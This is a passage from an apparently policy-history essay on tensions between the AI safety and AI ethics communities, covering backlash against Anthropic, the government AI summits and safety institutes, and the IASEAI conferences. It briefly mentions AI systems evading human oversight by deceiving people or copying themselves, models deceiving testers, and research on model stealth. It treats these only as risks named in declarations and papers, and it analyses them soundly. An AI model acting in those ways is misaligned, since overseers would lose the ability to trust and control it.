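The campaign targeted Amodei, whom Trump's allies presented as the face of "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Fox News targeted the funding in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026). Moskovitz backs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so conservatives were now making much the same complaint about this funder that critics had made over the Washington fellows.

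The administration's best argument was that if the United States slowed down alone, it could lose its lead to China without making the technology any safer. Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. Ethics researchers had asked a similar question about the 2023 statement, though few of them would have accepted his view that AI needed no guardrails except a strong and smart president.

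Some of the backlash came from people with a financial interest in it. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups associated with the AI industry. A few belonged to people on the left who regard safety fears as company hype.

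Johnston is a safety campaigner, and he mapped the accounts that promoted the attacks but not those on his own side. A sudden rise after a famous resignation also doesn't prove coordination. The evidence shows that industry figures helped spread the message, but not that they created it.

### What the public thinks

These attacks did not reflect a divided public. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly. Concern crossed party lines, few people thought either party handled AI better, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on the issue.

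About eight in ten respondents thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The first is the central demand of AI safety and the second is a present social concern, so most of the public evidently sees no need to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi's participants saw no need to either. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

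Extinction risk had thus become politicized among officials, donors and activists, while voters of both parties remained worried. Voters could also divide by party. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left of Congress, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. If Democrats adopt the idea while Trump keeps calling the danger a hoax, Republican voters may follow their party, as many have on climate change.

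### A statement signed by both camps

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, people from all sides of the AI debate published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself even as it warns that such AI could escape human control, and of using a reputation for safety to gain money and power. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

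The signers included Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Max Tegmark of FLI; Torres, who had opposed CAIS's statement in 2023; and Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence evaluates AI systems. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Metzinger and Huw Price. None of the four authors who answered the pause letter was among the roughly 90 signers the organisers displayed, but *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

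Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, argues that the statement's wording was vague enough for almost anyone to accept. Verdon, for instance, worried that Anthropic would use regulation to restrict its competitors, whereas many safety researchers want stricter regulation of everyone. The statement falls short of the "incompletely theorized agreement" that scholars had proposed in 2021, because these signers agreed on an opponent but not on what to do. They would probably have split over almost any bill.

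Some people found the statement vague, but Nathan Lambert, who supports openly available models, declined to sign because he found it too strong, even though he thought Anthropic was seeking power. Hendrycks said that many safety groups agreed with the statement privately but felt they couldn't sign without endangering relationships or future funding. Nobody can check this without knowing which groups he meant, and Hendrycks had organised the statement himself. If it is true, corporate influence can silence people in the safety community much as critics feared it would silence campaigners in the Partnership on AI.

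### Refused invitations and joint work

This dispute could most obviously harm a mixed forum by causing people to stop attending. There is little public evidence of that, because researchers seldom announce that they have declined an invitation and organisers seldom publish who declined. The dispute didn't dominate academic writing either, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found very few openly confrontational papers. Researchers may still have quietly avoided each other, but the letters can't have caused the changes at FLI and AIES, which came years earlier.

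Joint efforts are easier to find. In October 2023 FLI and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI and civil rights, published a letter supporting three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. The title called for licensing, the kind of rule that critics suspected large companies of wanting for their own benefit. In March 2026 FLI published a "Pro-Human" declaration, backed by a broad coalition, that warned about AI concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Three years earlier, Gebru and colleagues had accused FLI of neglecting that subject.

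FLI also took up some present harms. The same month, it announced a partnership with Florida's government, under the Republican governor Ron DeSantis, to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. FLI's public campaigns had broadened again, even though its grants and conferences had narrowed in the late 2010s. But its new partners were mostly politicians and campaigners, so the broader campaigns did little to bring fairness researchers back to its meetings.

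At AIES in 2024, Bristow and colleagues suggested five ways to reduce the conflict. Institutions could assign different concerns to different teams, and researchers could collaborate widely, test disputed claims, and ask the public for its views. People could also act as "surprising validators" by saying so when they agreed with the other side. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are a good example of testing a disputed claim, and Torres's signature in 2026 is a reasonable example of surprising validation. Separate teams are riskier, because each might work on its own subject and never deal with the other's objections.

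Most of the joint work after 2023 took the form of letters, which require less of people than a conference or partnership does. Signers only have to accept one text on one day, while participants in a lasting forum have to divide a budget, choose speakers and return the following year.

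## The government summits from Bletchley to Delhi and the safety institutes

The argument over extinction risk reached heads of government within months. In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI, at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. These summits were closer to a lasting forum than the public letters were, because many of the same governments and companies returned each time. But each host chose its own title, subjects and guests. Over 27 months the main subject moved from catastrophic risk to investment and economic development, and no host made discrimination the main subject.

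### The four summits side by side

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the first meeting to two dangers from the most advanced models, which it called "frontier AI". One was misuse, such as help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the other was loss of control.

Britain and South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, described it differently. Britain announced in *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* that discussions would focus on AI safety. South Korea's president wanted to "expand the scope of our discussion" to innovation and inclusivity, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). For the next two summits, France chose five themes, listed in the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and India chose seven.

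| Summit | Stated scope | Who endorsed the closing text | Catastrophic risk in the text | Rights and discrimination in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Human rights, fairness and bias mitigation |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks", with examples | Human rights, privacy and gender diversity, but not bias or discrimination |
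| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | 61 countries and regional blocs | None, though AI should be "safe" | Human rights and inclusivity |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, including skills, access, science and growth | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | None |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is less balanced between ethics and safety than it looks. The countries named fairness, bias mitigation and privacy among issues they called "critically important", but they made no plan of their own for them and welcomed the work of existing forums. The agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier risk.

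The ministers at Seoul were the most specific about danger. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces their statement, which gives two examples of a severe risk. An AI system might help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers wanted to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris text did not take up these risks or the thresholds.

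### Why Bletchley leaned toward safety

Britain wanted a subject that other governments had not claimed. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* reported that frontier risk was a gap Britain could fill, since the EU and the United States had begun to shape regulation of the industry. An EU official told reporters that AI diplomacy was already "a bit of a crowded space".

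The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, also cared about the subject personally. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* quotes a speech he gave a week before the summit. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. He wanted countries to agree on the first international statement about the nature of these risks. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something the government did not yet understand. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce to build that understanding.

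This combination suited AI companies well, because ministers would treat their products as historically important and study them closely but would not yet pass laws about them. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the "driving force" behind the summit. But his later job is poor evidence of the companies' influence in 2023. The public letters of that spring had already brought extinction risk to ministers' attention, and a government that wanted a distinctive role in AI diplomacy had enough reason to take it up.

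### The objections to Bletchley

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the signers, including the main British, American and international trade union federations, Amnesty International, Privacy International and Access Now. Access Now had left the Partnership on AI three years earlier.

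One of the signers' complaints was that the summit was "overly focused" on remote risks when algorithms were already getting people fired or denying loan applicants fair treatment. They also argued that dealing with such harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. This argument is more useful than the claim of distraction alone because it gives safety researchers a reason to care. An inspector who can make a company explain why its software rejected a loan has some of the powers needed to make another company explain its safety tests. The argument works less well for technical problems, such as how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

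The British government had already said that misinformation, bias and mass automation mattered, but that other bodies were working on them, including the Council of Europe, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G7. It did not want to duplicate their work. FLI had reasoned in much the same way when it narrowed its grants to AGI.

This division of labour was sensible, and the EU's AI Act has since done more about social scoring and facial recognition than any of the summits. But heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies seldom attend OECD working groups, so a subject sent there loses attention even if the experts are better. The government's own definition of AI safety was also much wider than its agenda. It covered many types of harm "caused to individuals, groups, organisations, nations or globally", which clearly includes harm from a biased hiring tool.

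The organisers did broaden the agenda somewhat. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told PoliticsHome that the original proposal was very much about existential risk and biosecurity. After feedback over the summer, the government added other risks, such as misinformation on a scale that could damage democracy.

### Who was in the room

The other complaint was that big technology companies dominated the summit while the people most affected by AI had little part in it. The government published a list of confirmed attendees, so readers can check this complaint.

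The Bletchley summit drew guests from both research communities, although its programme was not similarly mixed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 organisations from academia and civil society and 40 from industry, so companies were a minority of the organisations outside government. Seven of the 46 work mainly on extreme risks or are known for funding such work, including FLI, the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy. By a rough count, a similar number study or campaign on present harms, including AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the others are universities, academies and think tanks.

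AI Now and Mozilla are on this list, and they signed the letter even though they had been invited. But the list includes no trade unions and none of the large membership-based rights groups that signed. The letter was right that organised workers were not represented, but it overgeneralised about civil society.

The list of organisations also shows little about their influence, since not all of the 46 academic and civil-society groups on it got into the smaller meetings. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of three civil-society representatives "at the summit table". Kak praised the commitments to test models before release but warned that a handful of companies could entrench their dominance. The government later told the UK Parliament, accurately, that it had brought industry, academia and civil society together to build a shared understanding of frontier AI, but three seats were few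 for all of civil society.

The share of academic and civil-society organisations fell from just over half at Bletchley to a third at Seoul, where the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists nine of them and 18 from industry. Some of the reduction probably reflects the format, since the leaders met online and only the ministers met in person, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The balance between the safety and ethics research communities hardly changed. FLI and Concordia AI attended from the safety side, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and Humane Intelligence from the ethics side.

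Only two of the nine are Korean, and both are universities. The day before the summit opened, six Korean groups objected in the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. They said that the organisers had not invited groups critical of the government's AI policies, and the published list supports this. They also said that the organisers had not properly disclosed who would take part, and they wanted a forum open to all countries instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

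These groups accepted AI safety as a subject. They welcomed international discussion of AI's risks, asked for binding rules, and criticised the Korean science ministry for calling penalties for misuse excessive regulation. Widening the agenda to "inclusivity" did not satisfy them, because they wanted a say in decisions and the hosts mainly offered a share of the benefits.

### Why Paris turned to investment

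France wanted money for its AI industry, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the hosts announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the following few years. President Emmanuel Macron presented AI as a force for progress and France as a good place to run it, with plenty of nuclear power for data centres. Euronews (2025) described the country as "open for business".

The size of the Paris meeting also affected the choice of subject. Bletchley had about 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI, while Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Few of those countries have a company that trains frontier models, so a programme on controlling such models would have given most of them little to do, whereas jobs, energy, culture and access to the technology concern all of them.

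Public-interest AI fits this explanation. The Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit* describes the main project, Current AI, as a foundation with an initial $400 million for open datasets, smaller and more sustainable models, and ways to hold AI developers to account. A country without its own large AI company could use these and depend less on American or Chinese firms. But the hosts announced about 270 times as much investment for the industry as for the foundation, treating a euro and a dollar as equal.

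France changed direction before the government changed in Washington. The French foreign ministry says that more than 800 people had been meeting in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024, some months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, reinforced the new tone at the summit by warning that hasty legislation could kill AI. The two governments wanted much the same thing from the industry, though they disagreed about the closing text.

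### Why nobody was satisfied with Paris

Safety researchers were furious. Stuart Russell called the statement's failure to deal with catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. FLI urged countries not to sign it. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), Yoshua Bengio said that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously.

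If Paris had moved from AI safety to AI ethics, rights groups should have been pleased, and some were mildly pleased. Access Now, in *AI Action Summit*, welcomed Current AI and thought the closing statement had the right intentions on human rights, transparency and the environment. Müller and Spielkamp, who direct AlgorithmWatch, thought the sustainability of AI had become a lasting subject of international politics, as they wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris*.

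But overall, Access Now judged the Paris summit a failure. It said the statement was "devoid of tangible action" and the hosts had put rapid innovation ahead of rights and invited few civil-society organisations to the official event, especially from outside the rich world. It also noted that a new coalition on sustainable AI had no money and no binding rules. Both camps were therefore disappointed, safety researchers because the statement left out their subject and rights groups because it included theirs with little to back it up.

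Critics of both summits complained of missed opportunities. The 2023 letter used the phrase "missed opportunity" about Bletchley, and Access Now, Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all said something very similar about Paris. Even Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, which welcomed the sidelining of existential risk, argued that Britain had missed its chance to confirm the change by signing the statement.

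Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement. According to CSIS, Britain complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, which were close to the ethics community's vocabulary.

Discussion of AI safety continued in Paris, but mostly at side events. CSIS counted about 100 of these, some on loss of human control. Bengio spoke at many of them, having published the first International AI Safety Report, which had over a hundred contributors, a week earlier. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI and served on the summit's steering committee, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations even if the official results were thin.

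The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025) reports that safety researchers met in Singapore two months later, in late April, and agreed on priorities for research on dangers such as loss of control and easily made bioweapons. Max Tegmark, the organiser, said the mood was "exactly the opposite of Paris". A community that can hold its own conference has less need to compete for space on a government's programme, which doesn't help to keep the two communities in one forum.

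### A text that almost everyone could sign

The New Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes a five-day gathering of heads of state, policymakers and chief executives of large technology companies, and a $200 billion boost for India.

The closing text had 89 endorsers according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and 91 according to a later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The endorsers include China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the two governments that refused to sign in Paris.

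The declaration was easy for them all to accept. It is about access to computing, skills, science, energy efficiency and the spread of useful applications. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "rights", "bias" or "discrimination", or the references to inclusivity and diversity that the United States had disliked in Paris. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration comes closest to AI safety in a passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust" systems, which recommends technical solutions, suitable policies and industry-led measures.

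The large number of countries probably made strong wording harder to keep, as a large membership does at the Partnership on AI. If each endorser independently had a 5% chance of vetoing a sentence, the sentence would have about a 23% chance of being kept with 29 endorsers, as at Bletchley, but only about a 1% chance with 89.

This can't be the whole explanation, because governments don't object independently and the host decides what goes into the first draft. At Seoul, 28 endorsers agreed to a more detailed description of danger than the 11 leaders had. China attended the ministers' meeting but is not among the 28. South Korea and Britain had put severe risks on the ministers' agenda, but India did not do so in New Delhi.

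Nobody could have changed the declarations much by attending the summits. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, eight days before the summit began, and it is nearly identical to the final version. The Paris statement had also leaked in advance. This is normal in diplomacy, since officials prefer to draft before leaders arrive. But it means that a seat at the summit, which civil-society groups had fought for since Bletchley, gives less influence than a part in the drafting.

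### The safety institutes

Government institutes have staff and research programmes, so one might expect them to withstand a change of political mood for longer than summits, which last a few days. In the week before Bletchley, Britain announced plans for an AI Safety Institute to test new types of AI and study their risks. At the summit, the United States announced its own institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). At Seoul, leaders agreed to build an international network of such institutes.

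Like the first summit, the institutes were built around advanced models, so a lack of work on discrimination would reflect a narrow founding purpose rather than drift. The ethics community still had some presence. Under freedom-of-information law, the UK government released a list of organisations at a closed conference on companies' safety frameworks. The conference was mainly for companies that had signed commitments at Seoul. The list included the two countries' safety institutes and many groups known for work on catastrophic risk, such as Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It also included AI Now and Mozilla, but they were clearly in a minority.

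Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS reports widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would also drop "safety" from its name.

The new British name fits some of the old work better than the rest. Of Bletchley's two categories, misuse fits easily because it involves terrorists, criminals and hostile states. Loss of control fits less well because the danger comes from the system and not from an enemy, though a government could still treat it as a threat to national security. Discrimination doesn't fit at all, so after the change there was less reason to hope that the institute would widen its scope to include biased decisions.

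However, an institute's name is weak evidence of what its researchers do, because an institute can change its name and keep the same staff and tests. Stronger evidence that official thinking changed is that "security" also replaced "safety" elsewhere. Britain gave national security as a reason for not signing in Paris, and a year later the New Delhi declaration had a passage on security and none on safety. Governments that no longer wanted to discuss AI escaping human control could still agree that it should be secure.

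### How the host sets the agenda

No vote or membership list connects one summit to the next, so a host has far more freedom than the chairs of an academic conference or the staff of the Partnership on AI. The host picks the title, writes the themes, invites the guests and circulates the first draft of the closing text. Finlay, who advised the French organisers, wrote that France "chose to move away from the safety focus" of the earlier summits.

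Summits can change focus very quickly. The Paris summit came 15 months after Bletchley, whereas AIES took several years to change less, and much of its programme still depended on what researchers chose to submit.

A change of government can have the same effect without a change of host. In November 2023 the United States, under Joe Biden, endorsed a text about catastrophic harm and announced a safety institute. In February 2025, under Trump, it sent Vance to Paris to argue against hasty regulation and refused to sign a statement that mentioned diversity. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which mentioned neither catastrophic harm nor diversity. In Britain, Sunak's government left office in 2024, and its successor renamed the British safety institute less than a year later.

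The summits' change of hosts and the changes of government came close together, so their effects are easy to confuse. The move away from safety began at Seoul, while Sunak and Biden were both in office, and continued in the French preparations before Trump's election. New hosts explain most of what happened to the summits, though new governments better explain the American refusal in Paris and perhaps the British renaming.

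Economic interest also seems to have mattered more than hostility to people who worry about extinction. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* quotes the Stanford scholar Rob Reich, who saw a major shift from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest. A government with those priorities has no particular reason to side with either research community, because safety researchers might ask it to slow down the companies it hopes to attract, and ethics researchers might ask it to restrict what those companies sell.

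If hosts have this much control, a later host could bring catastrophic risk back as quickly as France removed it, or make discrimination the main subject for the first time. Neither happened at the first four summits, so this remains a prediction, and the series may end before it can be tested. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, in favour of existing work at the United Nations and elsewhere.

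### The same complaint about other official bodies

Civil-society groups objected to Bletchley, which favoured safety, and to Paris, which favoured innovation. Before Paris, in a letter published as Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance*, more than 40 signers asked for a permanent seat, open selection of participants, a duty to respond to what groups submit, and funding. They complained that organisers usually consult civil society only after taking the decisions. Most signers came from digital-rights groups or universities, but one co-founded PauseIA, a French group that wants to pause AI development. At least a few people on both sides of the extinction debate could therefore agree on who should get a seat.

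South Korean groups had a similar experience at home. The country's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. A coalition interviewed in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* says the science ministry shut civil society out of the law-making process and centred the law on supporting the AI industry.

In Brussels the problem was delay. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum in which companies, researchers and civil society can advise on how to apply the law. Applications closed in September 2025. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026) reports that seven months later the Commission's AI Office had still not announced the members or a first meeting, although officials were already discussing the Act's prohibitions and its rules for high-risk systems. Both are central concerns of the ethics community,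 but having them written into law did not guarantee it a place in the meetings about them.

In July 2026 another group of organisations wrote to the head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* questions the apparent absence of meaningful civil-society and academic representation on the agency's new AI for Good Global Commission. The signers wrote that officials too often invite such groups to observe, or ask for their comments after setting the priorities.

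The groups making these complaints don't criticize every forum. The July letter thanks the co-chairs of a separate UN process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for making a real effort to include civil society. The complaint about the Advisory Forum also rests on a date that anyone can check. This makes the complaints harder to dismiss, although groups that want influence will nearly always ask for more of it, and several of them signed more than one letter. Access Now signed the 2023 letter and the one to the AI Office, and AlgorithmWatch signed the letters about Paris and the AI Office.

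## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new non-profit, held its first conference in Paris, days before the February 2025 summit there. Its founders put both subjects in its name, which makes it a more explicit attempt at a mixed forum than any earlier one. People from both communities have attended, but few papers in a sample from the second conference deal with both subjects.

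### Who runs it and who pays for it

Stuart Russell chaired the steering committee that planned IASEAI from May 2024, and the founders incorporated it that November. CDAC Network, a humanitarian network that belongs to the association, says that international cooperation had stalled after the Bletchley summit and that the founders wanted a global civil-society voice on AI. The founders planned to support technical research and push for binding rules for companies.

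IASEAI's mission is to ensure that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The word "guaranteed" fits safety better than ethics. In the technical sense, a guarantee is a proof that a system meets an exact specification, and ethical behaviour is hard to specify exactly when people disagree about what is ethical. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), which joined IASEAI in November 2025, describes the mission without that word.

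The leadership also leans toward safety. Russell is president, and Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, has written about AI regulation with him. Amir Banifatemi, a technology executive, is on the board. The Council, which develops IASEAI's policies, has a broader membership. Its Community Committee includes Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who rejected the pause letter. Another member, Sasha Luccioni, gave the TED talk "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think," which Roytburg and Miller cite as a sign of how explicit the divide had become.

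IASEAI has more than 2,000 members, as well as affiliated organisations such as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a major funder of IASEAI. FLI's page *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), published five days before the first conference, lists a grant of $1,850,000. A second FLI page with the same title (2026) lists another $1,950,000. Both grants are for general support, so IASEAI can spend them on either ethics or safety. Together they are 21 times what FLI gave Wendell Wallach in 2015 for workshops to bring separate fields together.

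Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask how to design "funding-neutral spaces" for the two communities. It is unclear how much money IASEAI gets from donors other than FLI, but if FLI provides most of its funding, IASEAI isn't such a space. FLI has narrowed its grants once and could do so again. Still, FLI's funding did not deter Mitchell.

### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* gives the terms of entry for the first meeting. Most of the figures for the second come from the preface to its proceedings (IASEAI, 2026).

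| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | OECD headquarters, Paris | UNESCO House, Paris |
| Length | Two days | Three days |
| Selection | Free, by invitation, after people sent an abstract or a statement of interest | Double-blind review of 300 submitted papers |
| Programme | Over 40 talks; tracks included global coordination, safety engineering, disinformation, interpretability and alignment | 92 papers, 33 selected talks, five panels, keynotes and a workshop day |
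| Peer-reviewed proceedings | None | 57 papers in full |

The 2025 guests included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark from the safety side, and Mitchell and Kate Crawford from the ethics side. IASEAI brought back Crawford, who was no longer on FLI's programme by 2019.

The first programme probably leaned toward safety, since only one of those five tracks, disinformation, was mainly about a present social harm. *IASEAI '25* (2025), an account by the Center for AI Policy, a safety advocacy group, reports that many speakers thought AI was advancing faster than governments' ability to manage its risks.

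The 2026 programme seems to have had more for the ethics community, including a panel where Nathan Walker of the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab presented an index of AI and human rights. Two conferences are too few to show drift in either direction.

It is also unclear whether the conference is growing. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries in 2026, while CDAC Network says thousands of people took part in 2025. The larger figure may include online viewers.

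Peer review gives researchers a career reason to take part in IASEAI's conference, which matters because publishing rewards helped draw technical researchers away from AIES, the earlier conference for both ethics and safety researchers. IASEAI accepted 31% of submissions, almost the same rate as AIES in 2025. It published only the titles and abstracts of 35 of the 92 accepted papers, which probably lets safety researchers present work in Paris and still send the full paper to a large machine-learning conference.

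### What the papers are about

The estimate below is based on the titles of 25 of the 57 full papers in IASEAI's proceedings. The proceedings list papers alphabetically by first author, and these 25 run from Li to Scher. A paper counts as "both" if its title suggests that it applies the methods or concerns of one community to a problem the other usually studies.

| Subject | Papers out of 25 | Scaled to 57 | Examples |
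|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 14 | Testing models for stealth; an international agreement against creating superintelligence too early |
| Ethics | 8 | 18 | Bias in images and text; AI companies' environmental claims |
| Both | 3 | 7 | Safety tests for chatbots whose users show signs of psychosis |
| Neither, or unclear | 8 | 18 | Simulations for self-driving cars; public attitudes to AI governance |

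With a sample this small, each share could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Someone else might also sort the papers more strictly and not count two of the eight ethics papers, which are about technical methods for protecting privacy. The 35 papers published only as abstracts could have a different mix.

Even so, about a quarter of the sample is on safety, compared with about an eighth of the talks at the first AIES by a similar count. Some of these safety papers are clearly about advanced AI. The paper on stealth, for example, also covers situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Viktoriya Krakovna, who was on the first AIES programme committee, co-wrote that paper, and Jaime Fernández Fisac, one of the three editors of the proceedings, co-wrote two of the other safety papers. Some of the safety papers therefore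 came from the organisers' circle, though reviewers did not see authors' names.

One of the three papers on both subjects is Roytburg and Miller's study of the divide between them. Another calls for safety evaluations to consider cascading effects, which probably means harm that spreads beyond the model. The psychosis paper is the best example of work that combines the two subjects. It uses language models as judges, a common method in safety research, to protect people whom today's chatbots may already be harming.

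Three in 25 is 12%, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found critical bridging in under 2% of the papers they studied. But they applied a stricter test to whole texts, so the comparison doesn't prove that IASEAI does better.

### Separate tracks or shared questions

Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI as "an inaugural act of unification" but complain that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. If the conference did the same, the two groups would meet in the same place but hold separate discussions.

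They wrote this before the 2026 conference, so they were criticising the call, not the programme that followed. The organisers write in the preface that they decided against sorting sessions into "alignment, fairness, policy" and instead chose questions that no single field could answer. These included what makes an AI ecosystem trustworthy, how to protect vulnerable users, and what role AI should play in conflict and in democratic debate.

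The organisers argue that technical problems such as alignment and control are "entangled with" fairness, labour and human rights, so communities that seldom talk to each other need a shared vocabulary and a chance to test each other's assumptions. Each of the 15 sessions combined work from research, industry, policy and civil society, and ended with moderated discussion and audience questions. The organisers wanted people to disagree during the sessions, not just informally afterwards.

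This design answers the criticism well and improves on that of the first AIES, where the alignment authors sat on one panel and the bias authors on another. However, the questions named in the preface are mostly about society, and none is about controlling an AI system that resists control. Safety researchers with a technical paper on that subject may have been peripheral to the discussion. The sessions also ran in parallel, unlike those at the first AIES, so people could still spend the conference among familiar colleagues.

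A fairer test would look at which papers shared a session. Suppose the organisers had spread the 92 papers evenly over the 15 sessions, about six in each, and had drawn them at random from a pool that was 24% safety and 32% ethics:

- The chance that a session has no safety paper is 0.76⁶, or about 19%.
- The chance that it has no ethics paper is 0.68⁶, or about 10%.
- The chance that it has neither is 0.44⁶, or about 1%.
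- The chance that it has at least one of each is therefore about 72%.

Sessions built around shared questions should mix the two communities better than random sorting would, so both should appear in at least 11 of the 15 sessions. A much lower number would mean that the old tracks remained under new titles. Even a high number wouldn't show that the speakers answered each other.

### Proposals for keeping a forum mixed

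Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks, mixed review panels, shared benchmarks and required co-authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put more weight on structured disagreement, such as debates, adversarial workshops and joint exercises in which both communities try to make an AI system fail. Organisers have tried few of these ideas in full.

| Proposal | Closest attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tracks | IASEAI's question-based sessions in 2026 | Papers from both communities, but few on both subjects |
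| Structured disagreement | Moderated discussion in the same sessions | Unknown |
| Mixed review panels | AIES programme chairs from four disciplines, with no place reserved for safety | Safety remained a small part of AIES |
| Shared benchmarks | Individual papers, such as the one on psychosis | Too early to tell |
| Required co-authorship | None at the earlier forums | None |

A paper that spans two fields may go to reviewers who know only one of them, and mixed review panels are meant to prevent this. IASEAI hid authors' names from reviewers and let authors respond to reviews before the final decision. These rules reduce favouritism and help authors correct misunderstandings, but a reviewer can still mark down a paper for using an unfamiliar method.

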